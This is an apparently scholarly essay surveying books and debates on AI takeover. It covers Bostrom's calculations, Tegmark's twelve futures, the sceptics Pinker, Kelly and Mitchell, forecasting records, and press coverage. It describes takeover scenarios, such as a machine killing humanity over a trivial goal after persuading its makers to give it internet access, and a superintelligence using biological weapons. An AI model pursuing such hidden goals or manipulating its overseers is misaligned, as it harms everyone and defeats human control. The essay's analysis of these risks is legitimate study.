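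The historian Yuval Noah Harari fits none of the four groups of authors. *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, begins from the claim that people have largely brought famine, plague and war under control and will now pursue very long life, lasting happiness and godlike powers. Unlike Kurzweil, Harari doubts that most people will share in these gains. Modern states educated and vaccinated the masses partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If algorithms do the work and fight the wars, states lose that reason, and Harari foresees a "useless class" of unemployable people alongside a small upgraded elite.

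Harari also argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness, so a machine could replace a doctor without feeling anything. Brynjolfsson and McAfee missed this distinction when they imagined a resentful machine. Harari briefly retells the takeover story, with a machine that destroys humanity to calculate pi, but his main concern is the useless class. He presents all this as possibilities, meant to help people choose differently. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but he leaves out that people without jobs may still have political power through their votes, as long as elections matter.

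### Paradise or the end

Most of the warning books promise at least as much. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calculates the value of raising everyone on Earth to a comfortable Western standard of living. World output would grow about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth roughly $13,500 trillion today. Bostrom ends *Superintelligence* by hoping for a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), an online questionnaire tied to his book, Tegmark writes that everything people love about civilisation arguably comes from intelligence, so more of it could do more good. Barrat says the least about the benefits.

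The books promised abundance alongside danger partly because the same abilities could produce either. A machine that could cure every disease would understand biology well enough to kill everyone, and one that could reorganise the world economy could do so for its own purposes. If ability and goals are independent, as the orthogonality thesis holds, a machine's ability determines how large the benefit or danger is, and its goals determine which one people get. The promise also explains why most writers who warned of takeover wanted safer machines rather than none.

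Still, going from "very good or very bad" to "paradise or extinction" requires more assumptions. One machine has to pull far ahead of everything else, and its goals have to be either almost exactly right or fatally wrong. Without those assumptions, many outcomes in between are possible, and Tegmark described some of them in the dozen futures that Conn (2017) summarises for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the table, cyborgs are people who are partly machine, and uploads are human minds that run on computers.

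| Future | What happens | Superintelligence? | Who is in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | Mostly the richest, probably machines |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share everything and have a guaranteed income | No | People and uploads |
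| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Yes | People, up to that limit |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and lets them feel in control | Yes | The AI, mostly unnoticed |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use what it produces, for good or ill | Yes | Its keepers |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of people by a method they don't understand | Yes | The AI |
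| Descendants | AIs replace people, who regard them as worthy children | Yes | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who are miserable | Yes | The AI |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans research towards superintelligence | No | The state |
| Reversion | People return to a life like that of the Amish | No | People |
| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out by other means first | No | Nobody |

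Eight of the twelve futures contain a superintelligence. People die out in two of these and control the machine in one. In the other five they live alongside something stronger than they are, sometimes comfortably, and some people survive even in the zookeeper future. By the definition used here, a benevolent dictator that people had freely chosen would not be a takeover, but they might never be able to reverse that choice.

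The list also makes it harder to say what counts as a bad ending. Some readers will find Descendants worse than Conquerors, because everyone in it has come to approve of the outcome, and others will find it acceptable. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), a journal article, examines whether an ending of that kind would be so bad. Tegmark's survey asked people which future they preferred, who should be in control, and whether they wanted an AI helper to be conscious. Its 14,866 answers came from people who had sought out a website about the book, so they don't show what the wider public wants.

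### The cosmic endowment and the price of delay

Bostrom's "cosmic endowment" is everything a surviving civilisation could do with the matter and energy it could reach by spreading through space. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to his book, gives his lower estimate as 10^85 computer operations, enough to simulate 10^58 human lives. Bostrom assumes that simulating a brain takes about 10^17 operations a second. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so simulating a hundred-year life takes a few times 10^26 operations, which he rounds up to 10^27. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58.

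He had used similar numbers in 2003 to ask whether people should hurry. If our local supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars, and a computer built around each could perform 10^42 operations a second, the computers could together run 10^38 simulated people at once. Each century of delay would then mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for every second. Even without simulated people, and with only ten billion ordinary people around each star, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

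That looks like an overwhelming case for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay only shortens a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction cancels it. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives, *T* the number of years it could use the stars, and *d* the delay. If the delay buys one extra percentage point of survival, it breaks even when

**(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *T***

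If *T* is one billion years, which is short for a galaxy, it is worth waiting up to 10 million years to raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, and nearly 20 million years to raise it from 50 to 51 percent. This is why Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs a delay of over 10 million years.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on ethical assumptions. The calculation assumes that people who might never exist count as much as people who do, that their lives would be worth living, and that the value of many lives is roughly their sum. It values a tiny chance of an enormous good by multiplying the size of the good by its probability. It also assumes that a happy life in the far future counts about as much as one today. If we discount the future by 1 percent a year, the longest worthwhile delay for going from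 90 to 91 percent falls from about 11 million years to thirteen months.

### If only people now alive count

Many people care about their grandchildren but feel no duty to bring trillions of strangers into being. In 2003 Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them. With six billion people, reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth as much as saving 60 million of them, roughly the number who die in a year. That benefit is huge, but it no longer far outweighs the benefits of other good causes.

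Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if it goes well and stops ageing. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now would increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, so *x* can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

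Launching now or never is an artificial choice, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year, while one person in forty dies each year from ordinary causes. By his formula, waiting saves more expected life than it loses until the risk falls to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait a little over nine years and then accept a nearly one in five chance that everybody dies. If it starts at 15 percent, they should launch at once. Twenty-three years earlier, when he also counted people who might live in the future, he had argued that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

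Bostrom presents this calculation as only part of a moral view. He leaves future generations for later work, finds that discounting and caution about gambles often lengthen the recommended wait, and says that the results do not by themselves support any policy. His practical advice is to move quickly to the point where general AI is possible and then perhaps pause briefly, because safety work should go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He also notes in a footnote that the risk can be read as the fraction of people who die. Under the simple version, it would then be right to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, which suggests that adding up life expectancy leaves out something important, such as consent.

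### A religion or an ideology?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had reproduced the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect its transformation soon, and look forward to living in purified bodies. In the modern version, software replaces the purified body and evolution replaces God. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both hope and despair about the future at first hand. She attended a transhumanist conference in Britain where about sixty people discussed ending suffering through technology, and she studied the internet forum LessWrong, where some members dreaded domination by machines. She interprets both the hope and the despair as forms of anxiety about the present.

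These descriptions fit Kurzweil closely. They fit the warning books less well, because Bostrom and Russell promise no reward for faith or patience. In their accounts, disaster is likely unless engineers solve a problem. We also can't judge whether a claim is true from its resemblance to religion, since climate scientists and people who track asteroids also describe disasters that only prompt action can prevent. The critics have a stronger case about tone. A reader who notices the resemblance has reason to distrust exact dates and the feeling of living at the centre of history.

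The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political charge in 2024. They group transhumanism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and its hope of a better kind of human. They argue that this vision of utopia drives the race to build AGI, and that people who fear AGI share its assumptions with people who want to build it faster. Meanwhile, they say, the companies building it take people's data, use underpaid labour and release systems too general to test properly. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built AI for well-defined tasks.

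Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a similar case against a "techno-utopian complex" in research on existential risk. His best point is that Bostrom's early definition of existential risk includes a failure ever to reach technological maturity, which puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable society that stops inventing things. Ten billion people living well on Earth for a billion years come to 10^17 lives, a tiny fraction of the 10^58 in the endowment. Anyone who simply adds up lives must therefore regard such a world as almost as great a loss as extinction.

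Grba is less fair to Bostrom elsewhere. He complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would arise, although a chapter of the book compares several routes. He also objects that software would not make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that it might seek control as a means to something else. Grba makes a stronger criticism of Tegmark and Russell, that they write about "human values" as if people mostly agreed on them.

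James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had replied to the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, when Torres was already using it. They likened it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignores a left-wing tradition of technological hope. Tracing an idea to eugenicists does not refute it, though it is a good reason to ask whom the promised improvement would leave out. Bostrom's two calculations raise a further difficulty, because longtermism, taken literally, favors almost unlimited patience, while concern for people alive today, including the sick and the old, favors haste. If utopian beliefs drive the race, they do so more through the hope of personal rescue or profit than through calculations about the far future. But people can hold all of these motives at once, so Gebru and Torres may still be right about the culture of the companies.

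### The promise in the 2020s

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his old dates and expects microscopic robots to link brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He again devotes a chapter to the dangers. His 2029 date for human-level AI looked eccentric to many AI researchers when he first proposed it. By 2026 it no longer did, but that isn't evidence for or against his prediction about the robots.

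Bostrom (2024) later turned to the best case in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people build superintelligence safely and govern it well, so that human labour becomes obsolete and people no longer need to make an effort for any practical purpose. He compares them to a greyhound that has finally caught the mechanical lure. Everybody in this best case belongs to Harari's useless class. The happy version differs from the grim one in who owns the machines and whether the people who don't work still have a say.

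The heads of AI companies took up the promise too. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away and would bring prosperity hard to imagine. The following year, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), predicting that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, with cures for most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. Amodei disliked hearing others in the field talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and in January 2026 he published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His two essays are the closest of these to the warning books, but he was writing about a machine his company was building, and the earlier writers had wanted control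 settled before anyone built one.

Diamandis and Kotler open their 2026 book with quotations from nine technology leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, and call abundance a "rallying cry". Musk, who had warned of extinction in the 2010s, predicts that everyone will have everything they want. The quotations show how widely the word has spread, but *Abundance* may not be the reason, since anyone who sells AI has an incentive to promise plenty.

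The newer book has a chapter on the dark side of abundance. In their summary, Diamandis and Kotler give fractured attention, carbon emissions and technological unemployment as examples. They attribute the fear that AI threatens human survival to brains that evolved to look for threats and struggle to make sense of rapid change. People probably do overestimate some dangers for that reason, but explaining why people are afraid does not show that they are safe. Diamandis and Kotler also sort modern technology by the kinds of miracle in the Old Testament, and they list autonomous weapons that find and attack targets at machine speed under miracles of judgment.

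## Which books called the takeover fear mistaken, and how have their reasons held up?

Diamandis and Kotler attributed the fear of AI to the way human brains evolved. Other writers of the 2010s argued that the takeover story itself rests on mistakes. Most of their objections appeared in short, confident passages. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, spends a few pages on AI in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book of about 500 pages. Melanie Mitchell discusses superintelligence at the end of a book about how AI works, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made his case in an essay. Their claims about how long machines would take to acquire intelligence have held up much worse than their claims about what intelligence is.

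### Kelly's objection to the ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, posted on his blog, The Technium, in April 2017, Kelly objects to a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that arranges minds along a single line, as if intelligence could be measured like loudness. Zoologists have no such scale, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects hundreds of new kinds of machine mind, each good at some things, and thinks a mind that does everything won't do any of it very well.

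The computer scientist Ed Felten replied with a baseball example in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. These are different skills, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is better than Felten at each of them, and is therefore far better at the job. Felten adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's "heresies" were true.

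In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) cites studies which found that mental abilities tend to go together across animal species. He says the same of AI models, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best. The evidence from models is weaker than it looks, because abilities can improve together without being one property, just as cars have become faster, safer and quieter over the decades.

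Kelly was right that machine abilities would be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a version of his view, in which AI combines superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few people would make, and no single number can measure its overall ability. But he also predicted that none of the new minds would be general-purpose, and by 2026 the same model could write software, draft a contract and prove a theorem. A takeover also wouldn't require a machine to outperform people at everything. Humans dominate other animals even though cheetahs run faster and squirrels remember more acorns.

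His essay also disputes that AI was improving exponentially. Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence, and Kurzweil answered that AI advances by levels, each taking exponentially more computing and complexity than the last. If each level takes twice the resources of the one before, and resources double every two years, AI climbs one level every two years, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Kelly took this answer as a concession, and in 2017 it was. Since then the evaluation group METR has measured the length of the software tasks AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take a person. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kelly could reply that task length isn't intelligence, but he had claimed that no measure showed exponential growth.

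Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He objects that greater intelligence would not speed up a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider. Pinker, borrowing from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, makes the similar point that an AI that designs a better chip still needs somebody to build the factory.

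Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, imagines a mammoth making this argument about early humans: they may be cleverer, but I am much bigger, and thoughts do not turn into spears. The mammoth is right in the short run, but over the next ten thousand to a million years, depending on when one starts counting, humans did far more than even the most paranoid mammoth could have imagined. The thinkism objection is therefore a good reply to Barrat's Busy Child scenario, which goes from the laboratory to the end of the world in days, but a weak one to Tegmark's Omegas, who take years and pay people to build things.

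### Pinker on wanting to dominate

Popular Science adapted the passage on AI in Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* as *We're told to fear robots*, which brought it many more readers. Pinker thinks the takeover story confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people want to dominate rivals because their brains were shaped by natural selection, which is competitive, and that engineers could as easily design machines that think like shmoos, the comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear of AI to a worry that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and carry off our cattle.

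Pinker's argument is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and Bostrom agree that a highly intelligent machine could want anything, which reassures Pinker and alarms Bostrom. The usual reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, since a machine that doesn't want power for its own sake may still find it useful. Pinker's example of the shmoos doesn't answer this reply, because a machine devoted to feeding people might want a great deal of farmland. His objection does work against the malicious robots of films, and against the parts of Barrat's book that come close to describing them.

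Pinker then turns to the story of King Midas and calls the paperclip maker and similar scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange atoms and rewire brains but cannot tell what a person meant by "make paper clips". He considers working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

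Aaronson noticed that Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence conflicts with the rest of his argument. If the claim is true, a machine could understand perfectly well what we meant and still not do it, just as people often use great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Pinker was still right about something important. Language models turned out to be good at guessing what a user wants, and the idea of a machine that takes every instruction literally now looks dated. The remaining danger is a machine that understands what we want but pursues other goals it has learned, which *Enlightenment Now* does not discuss.

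Pinker otherwise relied on ordinary engineering, in which makers test machines before using them and keep adjusting them for safety. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", only about building bridges. Russell was describing how he wanted AI research to work, and a year after Pinker quoted him he published a book arguing that it did not yet work that way. Pinker's advice about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off was "Don't build one." Aaronson replied that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that a dangerous program would be easier to copy than a bomb.

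Pinker made a better argument, which few people quote, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, part of a 2019 collection. He complains that prophets of doom ignore laws, norms and institutions. If technology caused repression, he argues, Western countries should have become steadily less free as it advanced. But governments jailed and guillotined writers in the age of the quill, and today the countries with the most advanced technology tend to score best on democracy and human rights. The warning books do neglect laws, norms and institutions, and mostly describe a society that stays the same while the machine acts. But Pinker's evidence comes from technologies that people operated. A dictator with quills or telephones still needed clerks, informers and soldiers who might refuse, and Harari worried that a government with good enough machines would not need them.

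### Domingos on stupid machines

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that people worry computers will become too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that "they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world". He had used the line that spring, before the book came out, in his department's post *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (UW CSE, 2015).

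The line is odd in a book that is mostly about five schools of machine learning and Domingos's hope of uniting them in a single algorithm that could learn anything from data, which is close to what Kelly thought impossible. Yet Domingos put the chance that such a system would take over at zero, because computers have no will of their own and people set their goals. Pinker made the same objection, and it has the same weakness here.

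The half about stupidity describes a real problem. Mitchell describes how a graduate student, Will Landecker, trained a network to say whether a photograph contained an animal. It did well, but he found that it was relying partly on blurred backgrounds, which appear in animal pictures because photographers focus on the animal. A bank or hospital that relied on such a program would do harm without any superintelligence. Mitchell also quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who feared machine stupidity far more than machine intelligence.

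None of this is evidence against a later danger, and the Washington researchers seem to have known that. Their department's summary acknowledges that machines with general intelligence, though a long way off, would need safeguards, and it lists computers that may misinterpret people's requests among present worries. Domingos's joke is also awkward if taken as advice, because if the problem is that the machines in charge are stupid, the obvious remedy is to make them smarter and leave them in charge, which companies had done a good deal of by 2026.

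### "Decades away"

The objection that there was plenty of time probably reassured the most people. Pinker called AI progress "hype-defyingly slow" in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and expected people to be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Mitchell wrote in 2019 that she did not believe superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon". In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis advised readers who feared a robot attack to close the door, since robots of the time had great trouble with doorknobs.

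These writers mixed the claim that machines would not do certain things for a long while with the claim that machines did not understand what they were doing. Machines doing those things sooner than predicted would disprove only the first claim.

| Who and when | Claim about timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 2018 | He knew of no project to build AGI | DeepMind and OpenAI were already working towards it openly |
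| Mitchell, 2019 | Superintelligence is nowhere on the horizon | Nobody has built one, but laboratories now plan for it |
| Pinker, 2022 | Larger models would go on failing at questions like two trophies plus one | GPT-4 answered them the next year |
| Pinker, 2023 | He doubted that AI would improve exponentially | The length of task it can do went on doubling |
| Marcus, 2025 | A forecast of imminent breakthroughs in mathematics was "pure fantasy" | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems |

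The 2022 and 2023 entries come from Alexander, who collected them to embarrass Pinker, so they are not a fair sample of everything Pinker has said. The last comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reviews 18 months of predictions. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a model's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, guessed that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. It reached 94 percent by September.

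Many others also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd gave a result like Navier–Stokes a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, and says that superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, did worst of all. Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 62 and the result was 82. People who followed the field closely could predict a year ahead fairly well. Books that made predictions about decades were attempting something much harder, and on the evidence so far they should have left far more room for error.

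Russell had warned about this in 2016, recalling in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933 and that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. The story is a good argument against certainty, though it does not show that any particular invention is near. Todd also found that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, much as Pinker predicted when he wrote that jobs would not disappear quickly.

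The claim that machines lack understanding is harder to judge because it has two versions. The first is that machines without common sense cannot do tasks that need it. Marcus's trophy question was a fair test of that, and later models passed it and many harder ones. The second is that machines may do such tasks without really understanding them, and no number of successes can disprove this. It may be true, but whether a machine understands its plan matters less to the people affected than whether the plan works. The objection still holds as a point about reliability. A system that makes bizarre mistakes would be bad at carrying out a secret plan, and somebody might notice. But the same mistakes make it harder for its makers to be sure how it will behave.

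### Does takeover talk distract from present harms?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun complained that stories of AI takeover distract from more mundane and far more likely risks. Unlike the others, this objection could be correct even if a takeover were possible. It became much more common after 2022, when critics such as Gebru accused the industry of using distant dangers to avoid questions about biased systems and private data.

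Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps, each leading to the next. Talk of existential risk is supposed to raise hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, turn public discussion towards the future, and then shift legislators' attention there too. They found the first step, from talk to investment, weak. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it also explains why more people began to worry. Even if the talk did attract money, some of that money could go to fixing present problems.

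The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the psychological part of the claim in three online survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their analysis in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about what worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

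That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about the books. The participants saw a few headlines, not 300 pages of Bostrom, and answered within minutes, so the experiments cannot show what years of coverage do. People were also already so worried about immediate harms that there may have been little room for a headline to shift them. And the critics' main complaint was about institutions. Even if a person can worry about two things at once, parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Testing whether discussion of takeover crowds out other issues there would require counting hearings, articles and grants over several years.

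Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* has since made a more hostile version of the argument, calling the extinction story something the AI industry has imposed. The order of events counts against this claim, because Good, Vinge and Joy had raised the alarm before the present companies existed, and none of the four people who wrote the warning books ran an AI company. The companies did take up the story later, and a firm that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, so it is reasonable to ask what they gain by repeating it.

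### Who has changed their mind?

Pinker still rejects the takeover fear. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, and Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", and his first example is the paperclip maker. He accepts that AI has real dangers. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published that November, Pinker (2026) separates AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom. His example of doom is *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

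Todd also looked at this forecast, and thinks events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted, which makes it one of the more accurate. Its near-term predictions have therefore held up well. The ending Pinker ridicules is still in the future and depends on what goals the machines turn out to have, so Todd's evidence and Pinker's objection concern different claims. Pinker has a stronger case when he questions the odds. Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and there is no agreed way to check such a number.

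Jerry Kaplan called the fear "complete nonsense" in 2016, and Lehmann (2026) reports in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that he, too, still thinks so after that year's incidents with rogue AI agents. Mitchell debated Tegmark in Toronto in 2023, and the following year she told *El País* that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". Her reason was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, whereas her book had mainly offered the reassurance that no such system was in sight.

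Marcus has changed his position on policy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, chiefly because he thought companies were rushing out unreliable systems. Kelly had hedged the most, ending his 2017 essay by admitting "I could be wrong about these claims" and supporting work on friendly AI in any case.

The clearest changes of mind came from people close to the debate rather than the people who wrote the sceptical books. Aaronson wrote in 2018 that he strongly disagreed with those who ranked AI as humanity's most pressing problem, and in 2022 he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Mitchell opens her book with her old teacher, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, telling a room of Google engineers that their progress terrified him. He mainly feared then that human creativity would prove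 easy to copy. In 2023 he said some of his deepest beliefs had collapsed and he now expected machines to eclipse people soon.

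## How many people did the books reach, and did they change minds?

Hofstadter had followed AI for decades before it frightened him. Most people had not followed it that long, so a popular book could influence their views more, if they read it or heard about it from a reader.

The most specific readership figures are for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they come from his employer, the University of Oxford. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, Oxford's case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, which was used to allocate funding, reports that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies, come out in 31 languages and reached more than seven million people. The sales figure is probably based on real accounts, because the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, is a department of the university.

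By October 2020, Bostrom's TED talk had 4.8 million views on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube, or seven million in total. That total counts views rather than people, so it includes repeat viewings and views abandoned after a minute. A short talk is also a poor substitute for a 352-page book.

Oxford also calls the book a New York Times bestseller. It was 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014, which is a success for a university press but gives little indication of how many copies it sold. MIT, where Brynjolfsson and McAfee worked, calls *The Second Machine Age* a New York Times bestseller too, but neither institution gives a sales figure. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Harari's *Homo Deus* were also New York Times bestsellers. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so any ranking of these books by number of readers is partly guesswork. *Homo Deus* probably had the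 most, because it followed Harari's very successful *Sapiens*, but only a small part of it is about machine takeover.

Even if Americans had bought and read every copy of *Superintelligence* that Oxford counted, its readers would have made up only about one in a thousand American adults. National polls have margins of error of three percentage points or more, so they could not detect a change of opinion among those readers. If the book changed public opinion, it did so through people who talked about it.

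### From a hard book to a headline

Some of the publicity came before *Superintelligence*, which appeared in Britain in July 2014. Two months earlier, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published the newspaper article that Ford later used to open his chapter on the singularity. According to *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich 2023), a survey of the British press, a Hollywood film about AI, *Transcendence*, prompted them to write it. Journalists had been joking about the subject since 2012, when some tabloids called a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk the centre for Terminator studies.

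In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading, that people needed to be "super careful with AI", and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Within days *The Times* ran a story headlined "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'", and CBS News ran one about Musk and "nukes". Neither headline mentioned Bostrom or his book. In March 2015 Bill Gates told Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" the book. Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

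The book made the science list in the same month as Musk's post, but the main reviews also came out that summer, so it is hard to tell how much his post helped. His effect on the coverage is clearer. Nerlich found that from 2015 his name appeared more often in British articles on AI and existential risk, alongside Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. She also noticed frequent comparisons to bombs. Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons, and *The Guardian* quoted Bostrom likening humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

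The comparison conveys the stakes fairly well but the mechanism poorly. Somebody has to set off a bomb, whereas Bostrom's machine pursues a goal of its own. Readers of the headlines would have learned that clever people expected a catastrophe, but not why a machine might cause one without hating anybody.

Muehlhauser tried to correct this at the end of 2014, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the control problem. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he explained that the argument assumed neither that human-level AI was coming soon nor that a machine would "wake up" and turn malicious. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start early because the safety work might take decades. Muehlhauser also cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave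 an average probability of 8 percent to an existential catastrophe and 40 percent to an outcome that was good on balance. An 8 percent chance of catastrophe is alarming, but it is much lower than a reader would infer from a headline saying that AI "may wipe out the human race."

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), two long illustrated essays on the website Wait But Why, probably kept more of Bostrom's argument than any other popular version. Urban retold ideas from Bostrom and Kurzweil in the voice of a friend who has just learned something astonishing. He replaced the paperclip maker with Turry, a machine that practises writing friendly notes by hand. Turry persuades its makers to give it an hour on the internet, and later kills everyone on Earth so that it can go on writing notes. The story has a trivial goal, a hidden plan and a machine without malice, which were most of what the headlines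 had left out. Because Urban also drew on Kurzweil, he gave readers a choice between immortality and extinction. He mostly left out Bostrom's qualifications and the less dramatic outcomes.

### What the newspapers had been printing anyway

Coverage of AI changed before the books of 2013 and 2014 came out, which suggests that they did not start the public worry. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They paid three people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate each paragraph as hopeful or gloomy and to mark the particular hopes and fears it expressed.

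The share of articles that discussed AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, four years before Barrat's book. Fast and Horvitz did not know why, but they pointed to the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the panel of AI researchers that Horvitz had co-chaired that year as possible reasons. Hopeful articles outnumbered gloomy ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

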